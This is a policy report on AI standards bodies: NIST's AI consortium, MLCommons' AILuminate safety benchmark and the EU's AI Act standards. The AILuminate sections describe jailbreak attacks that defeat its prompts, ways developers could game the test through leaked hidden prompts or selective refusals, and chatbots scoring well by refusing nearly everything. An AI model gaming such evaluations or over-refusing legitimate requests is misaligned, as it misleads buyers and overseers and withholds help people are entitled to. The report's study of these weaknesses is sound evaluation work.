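NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, exclude individuals acting in a personal capacity from membership, so an independent researcher would need to apply through a university, company or other legal entity. Foreign organisations can join, and Citadel AI, a Japanese company that makes software for testing AI, was among the first members.

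An applicant begins with a letter of interest that describes the role it wants, its expertise and the products, data or other capabilities it would bring. The letter should not contain trade secrets, because NIST will not treat it as confidential. NIST accepts letters at any time and expects to review them about twice a year.

NIST selects from the complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, which leaves it little discretion. It also screens every applicant under internal procedures, and these could give it much more discretion, depending on criteria that the FAQs do not set out. Neither rule is designed to produce the balance that ANSI requires, so NIST could admit ten AI developers for every consumer group if they applied in that proportion.

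Successful applicants sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA), a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. NIST may offer a different agreement to organisations that cannot legally sign one. Existing members did not have to reapply in 2026, but the May announcement required them to sign an amendment accepting the consortium's changes. So an organisation that had joined to work on AI safety had to agree to the new purpose or, presumably, leave.

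The agreement must name everyone who takes part for a member, including people who help only briefly or never deal with NIST directly. A new colleague cannot begin until NIST has returned a signed amendment naming that person. The rule would have stopped Allied Tube from bringing in a crowd of recruits just before a meeting. It also inconveniences university laboratories whose students change every year.

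When the consortium launched in 2024, VentureBeat reported that members had to pay $1,000 a year. It is unclear whether they still do. NIST's current FAQs, May announcement and application page do not mention a fee. PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider* (2026), an automated summary of the May notice, describes membership as free, but those pages do not confirm this. A $1,000 fee is probably small compared with the cost of the staff time that regular participation takes.

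Members can contribute time, and NIST also asks for models, data, products, computing or other infrastructure, and workshop space. Large developers can supply all of these, while a small charity may have only its expertise to offer. MeriTalk names Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the members. If NIST develops a testing method on models that these companies supply, the method may work best on systems like theirs, even if nobody intended it. NIST does not guarantee that it will use what a member offers.

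### Who decides

NIST's published descriptions of the consortium do not give members a vote on its outputs. The agreement for another NIST consortium shows how the agency usually divides authority. A steering committee of members helps the NIST consortium manager plan and coordinate the research, but the manager has "final authority in all decisions". The AI Consortium appears to work similarly. NIST reserves the right to change the consortium's activities to suit government priorities, and it treats the draft standards that result as its own proposals. This gives the federal government more direct control than the frontier developers' plan, under which it would supervise a private standards body.

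Members don't vote, so a company gains influence mainly by persuading NIST's staff. It can send experts who understand how a model works, supply data for experiments and suggest wording for difficult clauses. If most of the usable evidence comes from companies, NIST's staff could become biased towards business, as other federal agencies did in Yackee and Yackee's study. NIST has final authority, so companies can't win by numbers alone, but it still might not hear from anyone else.

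According to PolicyRisk's summary, NIST would also have sole discretion over who takes part in any separate groups for national security research, and participation would be subject to further security rules.

### The six task groups

The May announcement and the FAQs assign the work to six task groups:

- The AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft group works on a proposed standard for finding out whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use.
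- The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity group supports a tool kit for NIST's programme on Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI.
- The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods group identifies gaps and unanswered questions in the science of evaluation and ranks them by priority.
- The Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations group, known as BENGAL, works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and susceptibility to attack, with the aim of making language models dependable enough for intelligence analysis.
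- The AI Documentation Cards group prepares templates for describing datasets, models, complete systems and the tests that people have run on them.
- The Chemical and Biological Security group, which NIST is restarting from the original consortium, shares new approaches to measuring and evaluating AI in those fields.

A test for harmful chatbot answers could draw on several of these groups. The methods group could check whether the prompts resemble real use, and the security group could advise on questions about dangerous pathogens. The documentation group could provide a form for reporting the results.

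Most of this work concerns evaluation and reporting results. No group's stated job is to decide when a developer should hold back a model. The 2023 programme came closer to this because it included guidelines to help industry develop standards for deploying AI safely.

### The zero draft on testing

A zero draft is a preliminary text that NIST prepares with stakeholders and gives to a private standards body as a starting point. NIST began a pilot project for zero drafts in March 2025. It says stakeholders had repeatedly told it that AI standards were needed quickly and required a wider range of expertise than usual. These aims conflict, because a committee with more varied expertise normally takes longer to agree. NIST therefore collects many of the arguments beforehand and gives the committee a fairly complete draft.

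NIST offered four topics and chose two, documentation and TEVV. It then released its outline for the TEVV standard on 29 July 2025 (Akin Gump, *NIST Releases and Seeks Comments on Outline for AI Testing*, 2025). Anyone could comment by email, whether or not they belonged to the consortium. NIST would consider comments received by 12 September for the first full draft, and later ones for subsequent versions. It accepted marked-up documents, lists of concerns and ordinary letters, all of which became part of the public record. Organisations could also host listening sessions for people who preferred to give their views aloud.

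The consortium is therefore only one way to contribute to the text. Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, lists it in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* alongside email, listening sessions and a separate AI Standards Coordination Working Group. Members of the consortium's TEVV group probably have more chances to discuss the wording with NIST staff than someone who sends a single email, but outsiders can comment while the structure is still open to change.

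NIST's *Outline* (2025) proposes a general framework and leaves particular test methods largely to an appendix, because the field is changing too quickly to standardise them in detail. Much of the framework distinguishes between terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation is any documented method of determining how far something meets a set of criteria. Testing is a type of evaluation that follows a strict, repeatable procedure to measure defined characteristics. Verification checks a system against its specification, while validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use.

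Under these definitions, sending the chatbot a fixed set of prompts and calculating its rate of harmful answers is testing. Checking that rate against a limit in the buyer's specification is verification. A chatbot that passes verification could still fail validation, so a school that wants to use it with young children also needs to validate it, which requires knowledge of the pupils and the setting.

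NIST also warns in the outline that evaluators will often have to accept probable rather than certain findings. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, is generally not possible for large models. Results also go out of date as systems and their surroundings change. Developers know a great deal about their models but often little about how customers will use them, and end users have the opposite problem. This is a practical reason, apart from fairness, to include both in the drafting.

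The draft would help an organisation set objectives and choose suitable methods, but the organisation would decide what those objectives are. The drawback of this general approach is that a developer could follow the framework carefully and still choose a lenient limit on harmful answers. By leaving that limit out, NIST avoids a dispute over it, and large developers remain free to set it.

On the day comments on the outline closed, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025), the country's largest business lobby, praised NIST's process as thoughtful and inclusive and repeated its support for voluntary, industry-led standards. This praise does not prove that the outline favours industry, since a broad voluntary framework could also be useful to other groups.

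After the outline, NIST is to write a full draft, revise it in response to further comments and submit it to INCITS/AI. This private sector-led committee represents the United States in SC 42, the international AI subcommittee. INCITS/AI would have to propose the text as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept it. From then on the usual international rules would apply, and NIST would have no more influence than a typical contributor to a national body. NIST doesn't expect to maintain the document. It expects the text to change at that stage, and people who had persuaded the agency to include a clause would have to defend the clause again before committees they might not belong to.

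On 30 July 2026, a year after the outline appeared, NIST's project page still listed the TEVV draft as an outline. The documentation draft had moved faster. NIST's *Extended Outline* (2025), also intended for INCITS/AI, appeared in September 2025, and the first full draft followed in July 2026. ANSI (2026) announced that comments on it would close on 16 September, and NIST said the next revision might be the last. So far the pilot has broadened access more clearly than it has saved time. If SC 42 takes up the TEVV draft through the ordinary route, the 38 weeks of formal votes and consultations are still to come.

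NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) covers similar topics to the zero draft but is separate guidance. NIST released the framework as a draft in August 2026 and took comments until 6 October. The zero draft has not necessarily reached the same stage.

### What members may say

The amended membership agreement allows members to make only one public statement about the consortium, in words supplied by NIST. In it, the member states that it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science that promotes innovative and secure AI, and that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used. In the FAQs, NIST tells members not to make other public statements and warns that it will take "appropriate action" if they do. They may repost news about NIST's AI work only if it comes from NIST. Members who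 want to publish an opinion piece must send the draft to NIST, whose staff and public affairs office review and clear it.

NIST's concern about endorsement is reasonable. Some of the statements it published at the 2024 launch read partly like advertisements. Altana, a supply chain company, called its product the only dynamic AI-powered map of the global supply chain, and Citadel AI mentioned its own toolkit for testing language models. Customers could easily have mistaken membership of a government consortium for a seal of approval, and a company that sells AI tests would have an especially strong motive to encourage that mistake.

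But NIST could have dealt with this by requiring the disclaimer and banning claims about products. The rule it adopted also prevents a member from saying publicly that a task group ignored a serious risk or relied too heavily on one developer's data. The ISO and IEC ban on publicly discussing other participants' positions is narrower, and it protects frank discussion without limiting participants' public statements to an approved paragraph.

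The rule on opinion pieces could be even broader, because the FAQs refer to "an external piece, such as an Op-Ed" without limiting the subject. NIST probably means articles about the consortium, since the question comes directly after others on publicity for the consortium. If NIST means any article on AI, organisations that regularly criticise government policy would be letting the government review their work before publication.

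These restrictions are harder on civil society groups than on companies. A developer that dislikes a draft can explain its objection privately, offer better data or send another expert. A small charity may have little to bargain with except publicity, and by signing the amendment it gives up most of its ability to speak publicly about the consortium.

The restrictions also make it hard to know what members think of the change in purpose. FedScoop described the new name and scope as continuing the administration's move away from safety. The National (2026) linked them to the 2024 Republican platform, which had promised to repeal Biden's order as an obstacle to innovation. Neither outlet quoted a civil society member for or against the change. Such members may have been content with it or had no strong view, but once they had signed the amendment, their public silence was no longer good evidence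 of what they thought.

### Accountability to members and outsiders

People outside the consortium can criticise it and comment on much of NIST's work. This includes the two zero drafts, the TEVV-Athlon framework and a draft about attacks on machine learning systems, which had a comment deadline of 18 December 2026. In late November, NIST's AI centre, by then using the acronym CAISSI, invited comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). A charity can therefore join and take part in discussions before a draft appears, or stay outside and comment publicly on the result.

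Outsiders can comment only on what NIST publishes. NIST shares the complete list of consortium activities, with their goals and outcomes, only with members. Its description of the zero draft process does not mention the written replies to objectors that ANSI requires. It says only that NIST may acknowledge significant contributions in the final document. Contributors can compare successive drafts to see whether NIST adopted their proposals, but may never learn why it rejected one.

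Members have few formal ways to challenge NIST. The FAQs describe no appeal against a rejected application or a decision on the work programme, and the agency that would hear a complaint also selects the members and polices their statements. Unlike a private consortium, NIST answers to the Commerce Department and Congress, so elected officials can correct it if it becomes too close to the companies it works with. This oversight also let a new administration redirect the consortium without a vote of its members. The zero drafts are harder for a future administration to change once they leave NIST, because it would then have to argue for its amendments in the same committees as everyone else.

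## MLCommons and the AILuminate safety benchmark

MLCommons is a private consortium that writes benchmarks, standard tests for comparing AI systems and the hardware that runs them. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, sends a chatbot 12,000 risky prompts, counts the unacceptable answers and converts the result into a grade from Poor to Excellent. The companies whose products are graded help write the test, whereas in the NIST consortium a government agency makes the final decisions.

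### Members, fees and decisions

MLCommons began in 2020 and grew out of MLPerf, a group that had measured the speed of AI hardware since 2018. It is a nonprofit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues rather than charities. Its 125 or more members fund it through fees. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* also credits sponsors with making the safety benchmarks possible.

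The fee list in MLCommons' *Get Involved* dates from early 2025. Companies with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 a year plus a one-time initiation fee of the same amount. For companies with 10 to 499 employees, each fee was $18,000. MLCommons planned to raise these fees in June 2025. Nonprofits and public bodies pay the same fees as companies of their size but, unlike those companies, cannot vote. University faculty can join free and get a vote after six months. Other individuals and organisations with fewer than ten staff can also join free, as observers, if the board approves.

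A consumer charity with 50 employees would therefore pay as much as a software company with 50 employees but have less power. That would be hard to reconcile with ANSI's openness criteria.

The AI Risk and Reliability working group, which writes AILuminate, is much easier to join. Participants don't have to be MLCommons members, and MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* invites volunteers with no previous experience or education. Time may be a bigger obstacle than money. MLCommons' *AI Safety Working Group* lists the group's 2024 meetings as every Friday at 8:35 a.m. Pacific time, which is late evening in India and around midnight in Singapore. Contributors have come from Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, as well as universities and nonprofits such as SaferAI.

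Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) report in *AILuminate* that eight volunteer-led workstreams developed version 1.0. The working group settled design questions, such as which hazards to test, by consensus. MLCommons' contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The three chairs came from Google, Stanford University and Eindhoven University of Technology. Ghosh and colleagues describe no ballot on the finished benchmark, so it is less clear who approved its release.

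Ghosh and colleagues write that the board of directors above the working group balances academia, small companies and large companies, but they do not mention seats for consumers or civil society. MLCommons requires its working groups to follow its bylaws and code of conduct and to keep high-level minutes.

Because competitors meet in these groups, MLCommons uses the joint-venture part of the antitrust statute described earlier. The Department of Justice's *Notice Pursuant to the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (2025) records that MLCommons reported membership changes that February so that claimants could recover only their actual losses. These notices show which organisations have joined or left, but not who influenced the test.

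### From proof of concept to version 1.0

Before a safety benchmark existed, Google explained why it supported creating one. *Supporting benchmarks for AI safety with MLCommons* (Sinha and Croak, 2023) compared such a benchmark to the five-star safety ratings that car makers advertise. The comparison suggests how a developer could benefit, since customers will probably trust a good grade from a consortium more than the company's own assurances.

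*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) presented the proof of concept in April 2024. MLCommons tested more than a dozen systems, published the results without naming them, and asked the public for feedback. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the developers of v0.5 had found problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixes for version 1.0, which MLCommons released in December 2024.

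Version 1.1 added French in February 2025. By mid-2026, MLCommons described AILuminate as a family of benchmarks. It had also released Jailbreak v0.5, a draft test of how well systems resist prompts written to get around their safeguards. The original safety test was still the only one with published grades for named systems.

### How AILuminate tests a chatbot

Version 1.0 covers twelve hazards in three groups:

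- Physical hazards are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- Nonphysical hazards are intellectual property violations, defamation, nonviolent crimes, hate and breaches of privacy.
- Contextual hazards are sexual content and specialised advice on elections, money, health or law, which may be acceptable in some products and not in others.

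For most of the crimes, a chatbot may describe the subject but may not "enable, encourage, or endorse" it. The rule for specialised advice is weaker, because an answer passes if it includes a disclaimer, such as one telling the user to consult a professional. The evaluators do not check whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot could give dangerous medical advice and still pass by adding one standard sentence.

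MLCommons paid outside companies to write the prompts. It considered more than 25 candidates, invited six to submit full proposals and chose three. Six MLCommons members scored the proposals, and a seventh managed the process. The companies wrote prompts as if they came from two types of malicious or vulnerable user. The naive user asks directly for something harmful, while the knowledgeable user adds a simple pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. Neither type is an expert who keeps adapting an attack until it works.

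MLCommons divided 24,000 of these prompts at random into a practice set and a hidden official set, each with 1,000 prompts per hazard. It published a tenth of the practice set under an open licence and provides the rest on request. The hidden set is meant to detect overfitting, in which a developer trains a model to handle the known prompts without making it much safer in general. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set.

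A group of language models then classifies each answer as violating or nonviolating. Ghosh and colleagues chose a group because a single off-the-shelf evaluator might favour chatbots from its own developer. To train some of the evaluators, MLCommons hired two companies to label sample answers. Three people judged each sample, and the majority decided its label.

The designers could also adjust how readily each evaluator calls an answer unsafe. They used entropy, a measure of how uncertain the evaluator is, calculated from the probability p that it assigns to each of the two labels:

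H = −Σ p log p

When an evaluator gives "safe" a probability of 95 per cent, the entropy of its classification is about 0.29 bits. At 55 per cent, the entropy is about 0.99 bits, close to the maximum of 1. Low-entropy classifications are more likely to be correct. The designers can trade missed violations against false alarms by changing the threshold at which they accept a classification. They chose to miss as few violations as possible, so the evaluators wrongly flag many safe answers.

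### From violating answers to a grade

AILuminate's score is the percentage of a system's answers that the evaluators classify as violating. To assign a grade, MLCommons usually divides this score by a reference score. It takes the two best-scoring models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and uses the worse of their scores as the reference.

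If those two models gave 96 and 120 violating answers to the 12,000 official prompts, the reference score would be 120 out of 12,000, or 1 per cent. A chatbot with 60 violating answers would score 0.5 per cent, and its ratio to the reference would be 0.5, just low enough for Very Good. One more violating answer would reduce its grade to Good. The table applies the technical paper's thresholds to this invented reference score.

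| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all answers | 0–12 |
| Very Good | No more than half the reference rate | 13–60 |
| Good | More than half but less than 1.5 times the reference rate | 61–179 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times but less than 3 times the reference rate | 180–359 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 360 or more |

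Only Excellent has a fixed limit, while the other grades depend on how well small open models perform at the time. If the reference models improved to 60 violating answers, the chatbot with 60 would drop from Very Good to Good without having changed. Ghosh and colleagues intended expectations to rise in this way as the technology improves.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that false alarms affect grades much less than scores because they affect the reference system too, but this only partly corrects for them. Suppose the evaluators catch every real violation but also flag 1 per cent of safe answers. The chatbot with 60 real violations would be recorded as having about 179, and the reference system would have about 239 instead of 120. The ratio would rise from 0.5 to 0.75, so the chatbot would fall to Good. A much worse chatbot with 360 real violations would rise from Poor to Fair, because adding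 a similar number to both sides brings the ratio closer to one. Excellent would be practically unattainable, since even a perfectly safe chatbot would have about 120 false alarms.

The real error rate may be higher or lower than 1 per cent, but Ghosh and colleagues accept that the margin of error can span more than one grade. Hazard grades are probably even less stable, because each depends on only 1,000 answers and a difference of one or two can move a chatbot into another grade.

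### Choices in which members have a stake

The choice of hazards determines what developers have to fix. The working group included intellectual property violations and defamation, which can expose developers to lawsuits, so it didn't simply choose easy ones. But most of the list concerns what a chatbot tells an ill-intentioned or vulnerable user in a single answer. The list leaves out social bias, harm that builds up over a long conversation, and models that deceive their developers or evade monitoring. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the first two omissions, and a workstream has since studied gender stereotypes.

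Grade boundaries matter commercially because the top-level grade is meant for people deciding whether to release, buy or permit a system. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* defines Good as both a "competitive" level of safety and the "minimum acceptable" one. These are different claims, since a chatbot can match the best small open models and still be too dangerous for a school. The method includes no separate step to decide what is acceptable. By definition, at least two small open models must receive Good or better, however unsafe the whole field may be.

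The developer of a small open model can also affect its rivals' grades, because its model may become part of the reference system. Google's Gemma 2 9b and a small model in Microsoft's Phi family were among the systems in the first English results. Choosing the best performers by a published rule is a reasonable safeguard, since members cannot simply nominate a weak model. But members still had to choose the 15-billion-parameter limit, and a higher limit might have produced a stricter reference.

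MLCommons considered safety models including Meta's LlamaGuard and Google's ShieldGemma as evaluators for the benchmark. It keeps the final selection secret so that developers cannot copy it into their products as a filter. This is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a company's own model is helping to grade its chatbot.

Developers may also be able to see prompts from the hidden test. Many commercial chatbots run only on their developers' servers or those of a hosting company, so MLCommons has to send the official prompts there. It warns that people who record prompts can easily include them in training data by accident. Developers can also prepare with an online practice test, which uses the private evaluator and about half of the full prompt set, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. In a list of possible weaknesses attached to the technical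 paper, MLCommons recorded that it had not limited developers to a very small number of evaluations.

Some developers can keep their results out of the report. MLCommons' French results page, *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, lists three eligible systems under the heading "Opt Out": a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a version of Llama that NVIDIA had modified. Their providers had either prohibited benchmarking or asked MLCommons to omit the results. NVIDIA employs the technical paper's first author, so a company that helped write the test avoided a published French grade for this model. MLCommons does name the missing systems, so buyers can ask why they were left out.

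Sponsors had a different advantage, the option to be included in the first release. MLCommons also selected Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for that release as the four developers of greatest public interest. In 2025 MLCommons announced a benchmarking policy intended to give developers notice and a practice test while keeping coverage up to date.

Independent researchers cannot easily fill the gaps. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing unofficial results, even from the openly licensed demonstration prompts. This stops a company from advertising a flattering practice score, but it also discourages a researcher from publishing a poor score for a system whose developer opted out, at least under the AILuminate name. The guidelines also cover people who have never joined MLCommons, whereas NIST's restrictions apply to members of its consortium.

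### Safeguards and criticism

MLCommons answers the charge of conflict of interest by pointing to its directors' legal duties to the organisation, its open process and its use of several outside prompt suppliers. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" for anyone to cheat. Using outside suppliers is a real safeguard. The directors' duties are less reassuring because the directors owe them to the consortium, whose stated mission is to accelerate beneficial AI, and not to the public. The claim about incentives is hard to accept when a higher grade could help a company sell its product.

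The rules against gaming the test are stricter. A developer may not advertise a grade for a system whose instructions, weights or safety features differ from those MLCommons tested, or train a chatbot to selectively refuse the benchmark's topics. MLCommons can require periodic declarations, publicly correct false claims and permanently ban a system. A ban is a more serious threat to companies that want to display a grade than to those that would rather not have one.

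Gray Swan, an AI security company, tries to stay independent in a different way. When it announced a public tracker of AI hazards, it stated that it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and publishes a policy on conflicts of interest (Gray Swan, 2026). It still has ties to the industry, since it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks with NVIDIA and does private evaluations for AI developers.

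The most serious technical criticism is that AILuminate's standard prompts are too easy. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models were rated Good or Very Good, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attacks. MLCommons had evidence of this problem when it published the technical paper. PRISM Eval, a French company it had commissioned, had found that adapting a prompt to a particular model could raise the success rate of attacks from 8 to 78 per cent in fewer than five steps.

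MLCommons responded with the draft jailbreak benchmark. It limits the draft mainly to open-weight models and removes model names from the results, as is its policy for unfinished benchmarks. This is reasonable while the method may still be wrong, but it means buyers can see a named chatbot's grade under mild pressure and not how much less safe it becomes under attack.

A chatbot can also earn a high grade by refusing almost every request, because AILuminate does not measure usefulness. MLCommons accepts this limitation but considers such systems rare. Most customers would reject a chatbot that refused everything, but one that refused too many legitimate questions about suicide or sexual health might still sell well.

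### Outside comments and other languages

Outsiders can join the working group or send an email, and they could respond to the proof of concept before version 1.0. But Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the development process had no public comment period. An outsider who objected to a hazard definition had no fixed deadline for objecting and no right to the written answer that ANSI requires. Developers who dispute a grade can write to MLCommons, but it will not show them which official prompts their system failed.

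The lack of wider comment matters especially outside the United States. An international team wrote the prompts and guidance, but in American English and to American cultural norms. MLCommons worked with the AI Verify Foundation, a Singapore-based nonprofit that develops testing tools, to add French. The main suppliers could use machine translation if people revised the results.

MLCommons commissioned Tattle Civic Tech, an Indian organisation, to write Hindi prompts because translated prompts and a superficial knowledge of Indian culture had limitations. Tattle worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 prompts on hate and 1,000 on sex-related crimes. The AI Verify Foundation is leading the work on Chinese. In mid-2026 MLCommons listed Chinese as available but also described it as still in development, and the published results covered only English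 and French.

MLCommons also asked Masakhane, a grassroots group of researchers, to study which African languages were ready for a future benchmark. Others have since moved faster. tech.africa's *African crowd builds 4,216 AI safety tests in 8 languages* (2026) describes a public contest in which 307 contributors produced usable tests in languages including Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. The project gives local speakers more influence over the questions, but buyers cannot yet use it to compare the safety of chatbots because the organisers did not publish grades for any model.

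### Use in standards and law

MLCommons has begun to influence formal standards. In late 2025 it announced that two ISO/IEC standards on AI testing, 42119-2 and 42119-3, cited its benchmarks as examples of standardised methods. The announcement did not single out AILuminate, and being cited as an example in a standard does not make a benchmark mandatory.

MLCommons is also helping to write ISO/IEC 42119-8, which will offer guidance on what makes a good benchmark, including for safety tests of generative AI. Its experience is relevant, but it has an interest in a definition of a good benchmark that its own product meets. MLCommons repeated the saying that "standards are made by those in the room" when it invited its members to contribute.

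No law or public procurement rule appears to have required an AILuminate grade by late 2026. The OECD lists the benchmark in a catalogue of tools, which gives it publicity but no legal force. A government buyer could require a grade of "Good" or better in a tender, but it would then be relying on prompts and evaluators that neither it nor a losing bidder could inspect.

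## European standards for the AI Act: from the Commission's request to legal effect

In the European Union, by contrast, a company can improve its legal position by following harmonised standards, which recognised European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, relies on these standards for high-risk systems, such as software for hiring staff, running critical infrastructure or helping the police. A joint committee of two private organisations, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology), is writing the standards for the Act. The first of them gained legal effect in October 2026.

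### How a private text gains legal effect

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to harmonised standards. The AI Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, but it doesn't specify how to measure the accuracy of a program that ranks job applicants. The company that sells the program can devise its own method and defend it to the authorities, or it can follow a harmonised standard.

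A company that follows the standard gains a presumption of conformity, provided the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. Authorities must then assume that the company's program meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the program does not comply. The standard is voluntary, but a company that ignores it takes on more work and more legal risk.

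Each harmonised standard has an annex that matches its clauses to articles of the law, and the presumption of conformity covers only the articles listed there. A standard on record-keeping would not help the hiring company prove that its program is accurate.

The Official Journal publishes only a reference to the standard, and national standards bodies sell the text. Germany's DIN (2026) charges at least €149.80 for the German edition of the first AI Act standard. The EU's Court of Justice has become less willing to treat harmonised standards as purely private. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it held that the Commission must monitor their drafting in detail and check the result before citing it. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them because they form part of EU law.

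The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into the European Commission's oversight of the AI standards. In its reply, the Commission accepted that it has a central role before, during and after drafting, but maintained that it may not interfere with a standard's technical content if the standard meets the legal requirements. This distinction is hard to keep in practice, because the standards bodies know that a text the Commission dislikes will have no legal effect.

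### The requests of 2023 and 2025

A harmonised standard starts with a formal request, which CEN and CENELEC may refuse. The Commission made its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, so the drafters began work from a proposal that legislators were still changing. On 23 June 2025, the Commission replaced that request with a second one that reflected the final law and set a new deadline.

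The *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Commission asked for objectively verifiable criteria and test methods where applicable. It also required a progress report every three months, including an account of how CEN and CENELEC had helped small firms and civil society take part.

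The decision gave the drafters until 31 August 2025, only ten weeks after its adoption. But in September the committee's secretariat gave August 2026 as the new deadline in a presentation to national officials (Council of the EU, *Standards in support of AI Act*, 2025). The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace it if some standards are still unfinished by then.

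### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not qualify

The quickest way to get a quality management standard would have been to adopt an existing one. ISO and IEC had published ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, in 2023. The Commission examined whether this standard could satisfy Article 17 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. A provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

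The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable because its understanding of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and is concerned with people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

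Suppose the hiring program wrongly rejects many older applicants. A company that considers its own objectives might worry about lawsuits and lost customers, but accept the problem if both seemed unlikely. Under the AI Act, the harm to the applicants counts even if none of them ever finds out. Organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 must also assess how their systems affect people, but they have more freedom to decide what to do about the results.

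In the 2025 request, the Commission told CEN and CENELEC not to base harmonised standards on ISO or IEC texts unless they could ensure compatibility with the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore gives a company no presumption of conformity with Article 17, though the company can reuse much of its paperwork. People may still confuse ISO/IEC 42001 with a harmonised standard, because CEN and CENELEC began a separate enquiry in November 2025 on adopting it as a European standard. Adoption would not make it a harmonised one.

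### EN 18286 from working group to citation

The replacement was EN 18286, a new quality management standard for the AI Act. Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) produced it. CEN and CENELEC set up the committee in June 2021, and Danish Standards, the national standards body, provides its secretariat.

JTC 21 consists of national delegations. Experts normally join through a national standards body and work in one or more of five working groups, which cover strategy, operations, engineering, societal questions and cybersecurity. Four EU-funded organisations also take part on behalf of small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. According to training slides from CEN-CENELEC (2026), they have the same rights as other experts in working groups but are only observers in the committee itself. They cannot vote, but they may submit an opinion on a draft, and every national body can see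 that opinion while voting is open. Critics dispute whether industry dominates the working groups.

Seven Commission officials are also registered as observers. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not vote or write the text.

The working group on operational aspects drafted EN 18286. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, by adamleonsmith, dates the project's approval to October 2024. In June 2025 the group tested an early version in an internal committee ballot, which drew a "substantial number of comments", according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The group dealt with them over the summer and early autumn, and on 14 October it agreed unanimously on a text to put to the public.

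#### The public enquiry

The public enquiry is CEN and CENELEC's version of public comment. For EN 18286 it lasted twelve weeks (30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026), the same length as an ISO enquiry vote. According to the December 2025 edition of the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, any stakeholder from a member country may comment, even without belonging to the national standards body.

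Comments still pass through the national body that runs each country's consultation. The committee's secretariat has asked these bodies to ensure that comments "reflect national consensus". A charity can send an objection more easily than it could at ISO, but the objection may go no further than the national body if other interests in the country oppose it.

Access also varied between countries. The Greek national body showed the draft on its online portal. In Germany, DIN (2026) ran its consultation on a German and English edition from 20 February to 20 April 2026, starting four weeks after the European enquiry had closed. It listed that draft for sale at €149.80 or more. Comments from this consultation came too late for the European enquiry but could probably still shape Germany's position in the final vote. ETUC warned that some national consultations might close early.

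#### The national votes

As at ISO, national bodies vote on a draft at the enquiry and again after the working group has revised it. CEN and CENELEC call the second ballot the Formal Vote. Each has members in 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Türkiye and the United Kingdom.

These votes are weighted by population. In recent editions of the CEN and CENELEC rules, a standard needs the support of at least 55 per cent of the members that vote, and those members must represent at least 65 per cent of the voting countries' combined population. Abstentions do not count. A few large countries can therefore block a standard that most members support, whereas ISO votes are not weighted by size. Once CEN and CENELEC adopt a standard, their members must adopt it unchanged as a national standard.

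The Formal Vote on EN 18286 closed on 11 June 2026, according to the stage record in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The record does not show how each country voted, so a German or Greek company could not use it to find out whether its national body had supported the text.

#### The Commission's assessment

Even after it was approved, EN 18286 had no legal effect until the Commission had assessed and cited it. The Commission often uses outside consultants to check harmonised standards, but for the AI Act it chose to rely on its own AI Office, with help from its Joint Research Centre. They work from a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC, under which a standard should, among other things, be consistent with EU law, leave no room for arbitrary choices and contain tests that others can reproduce.

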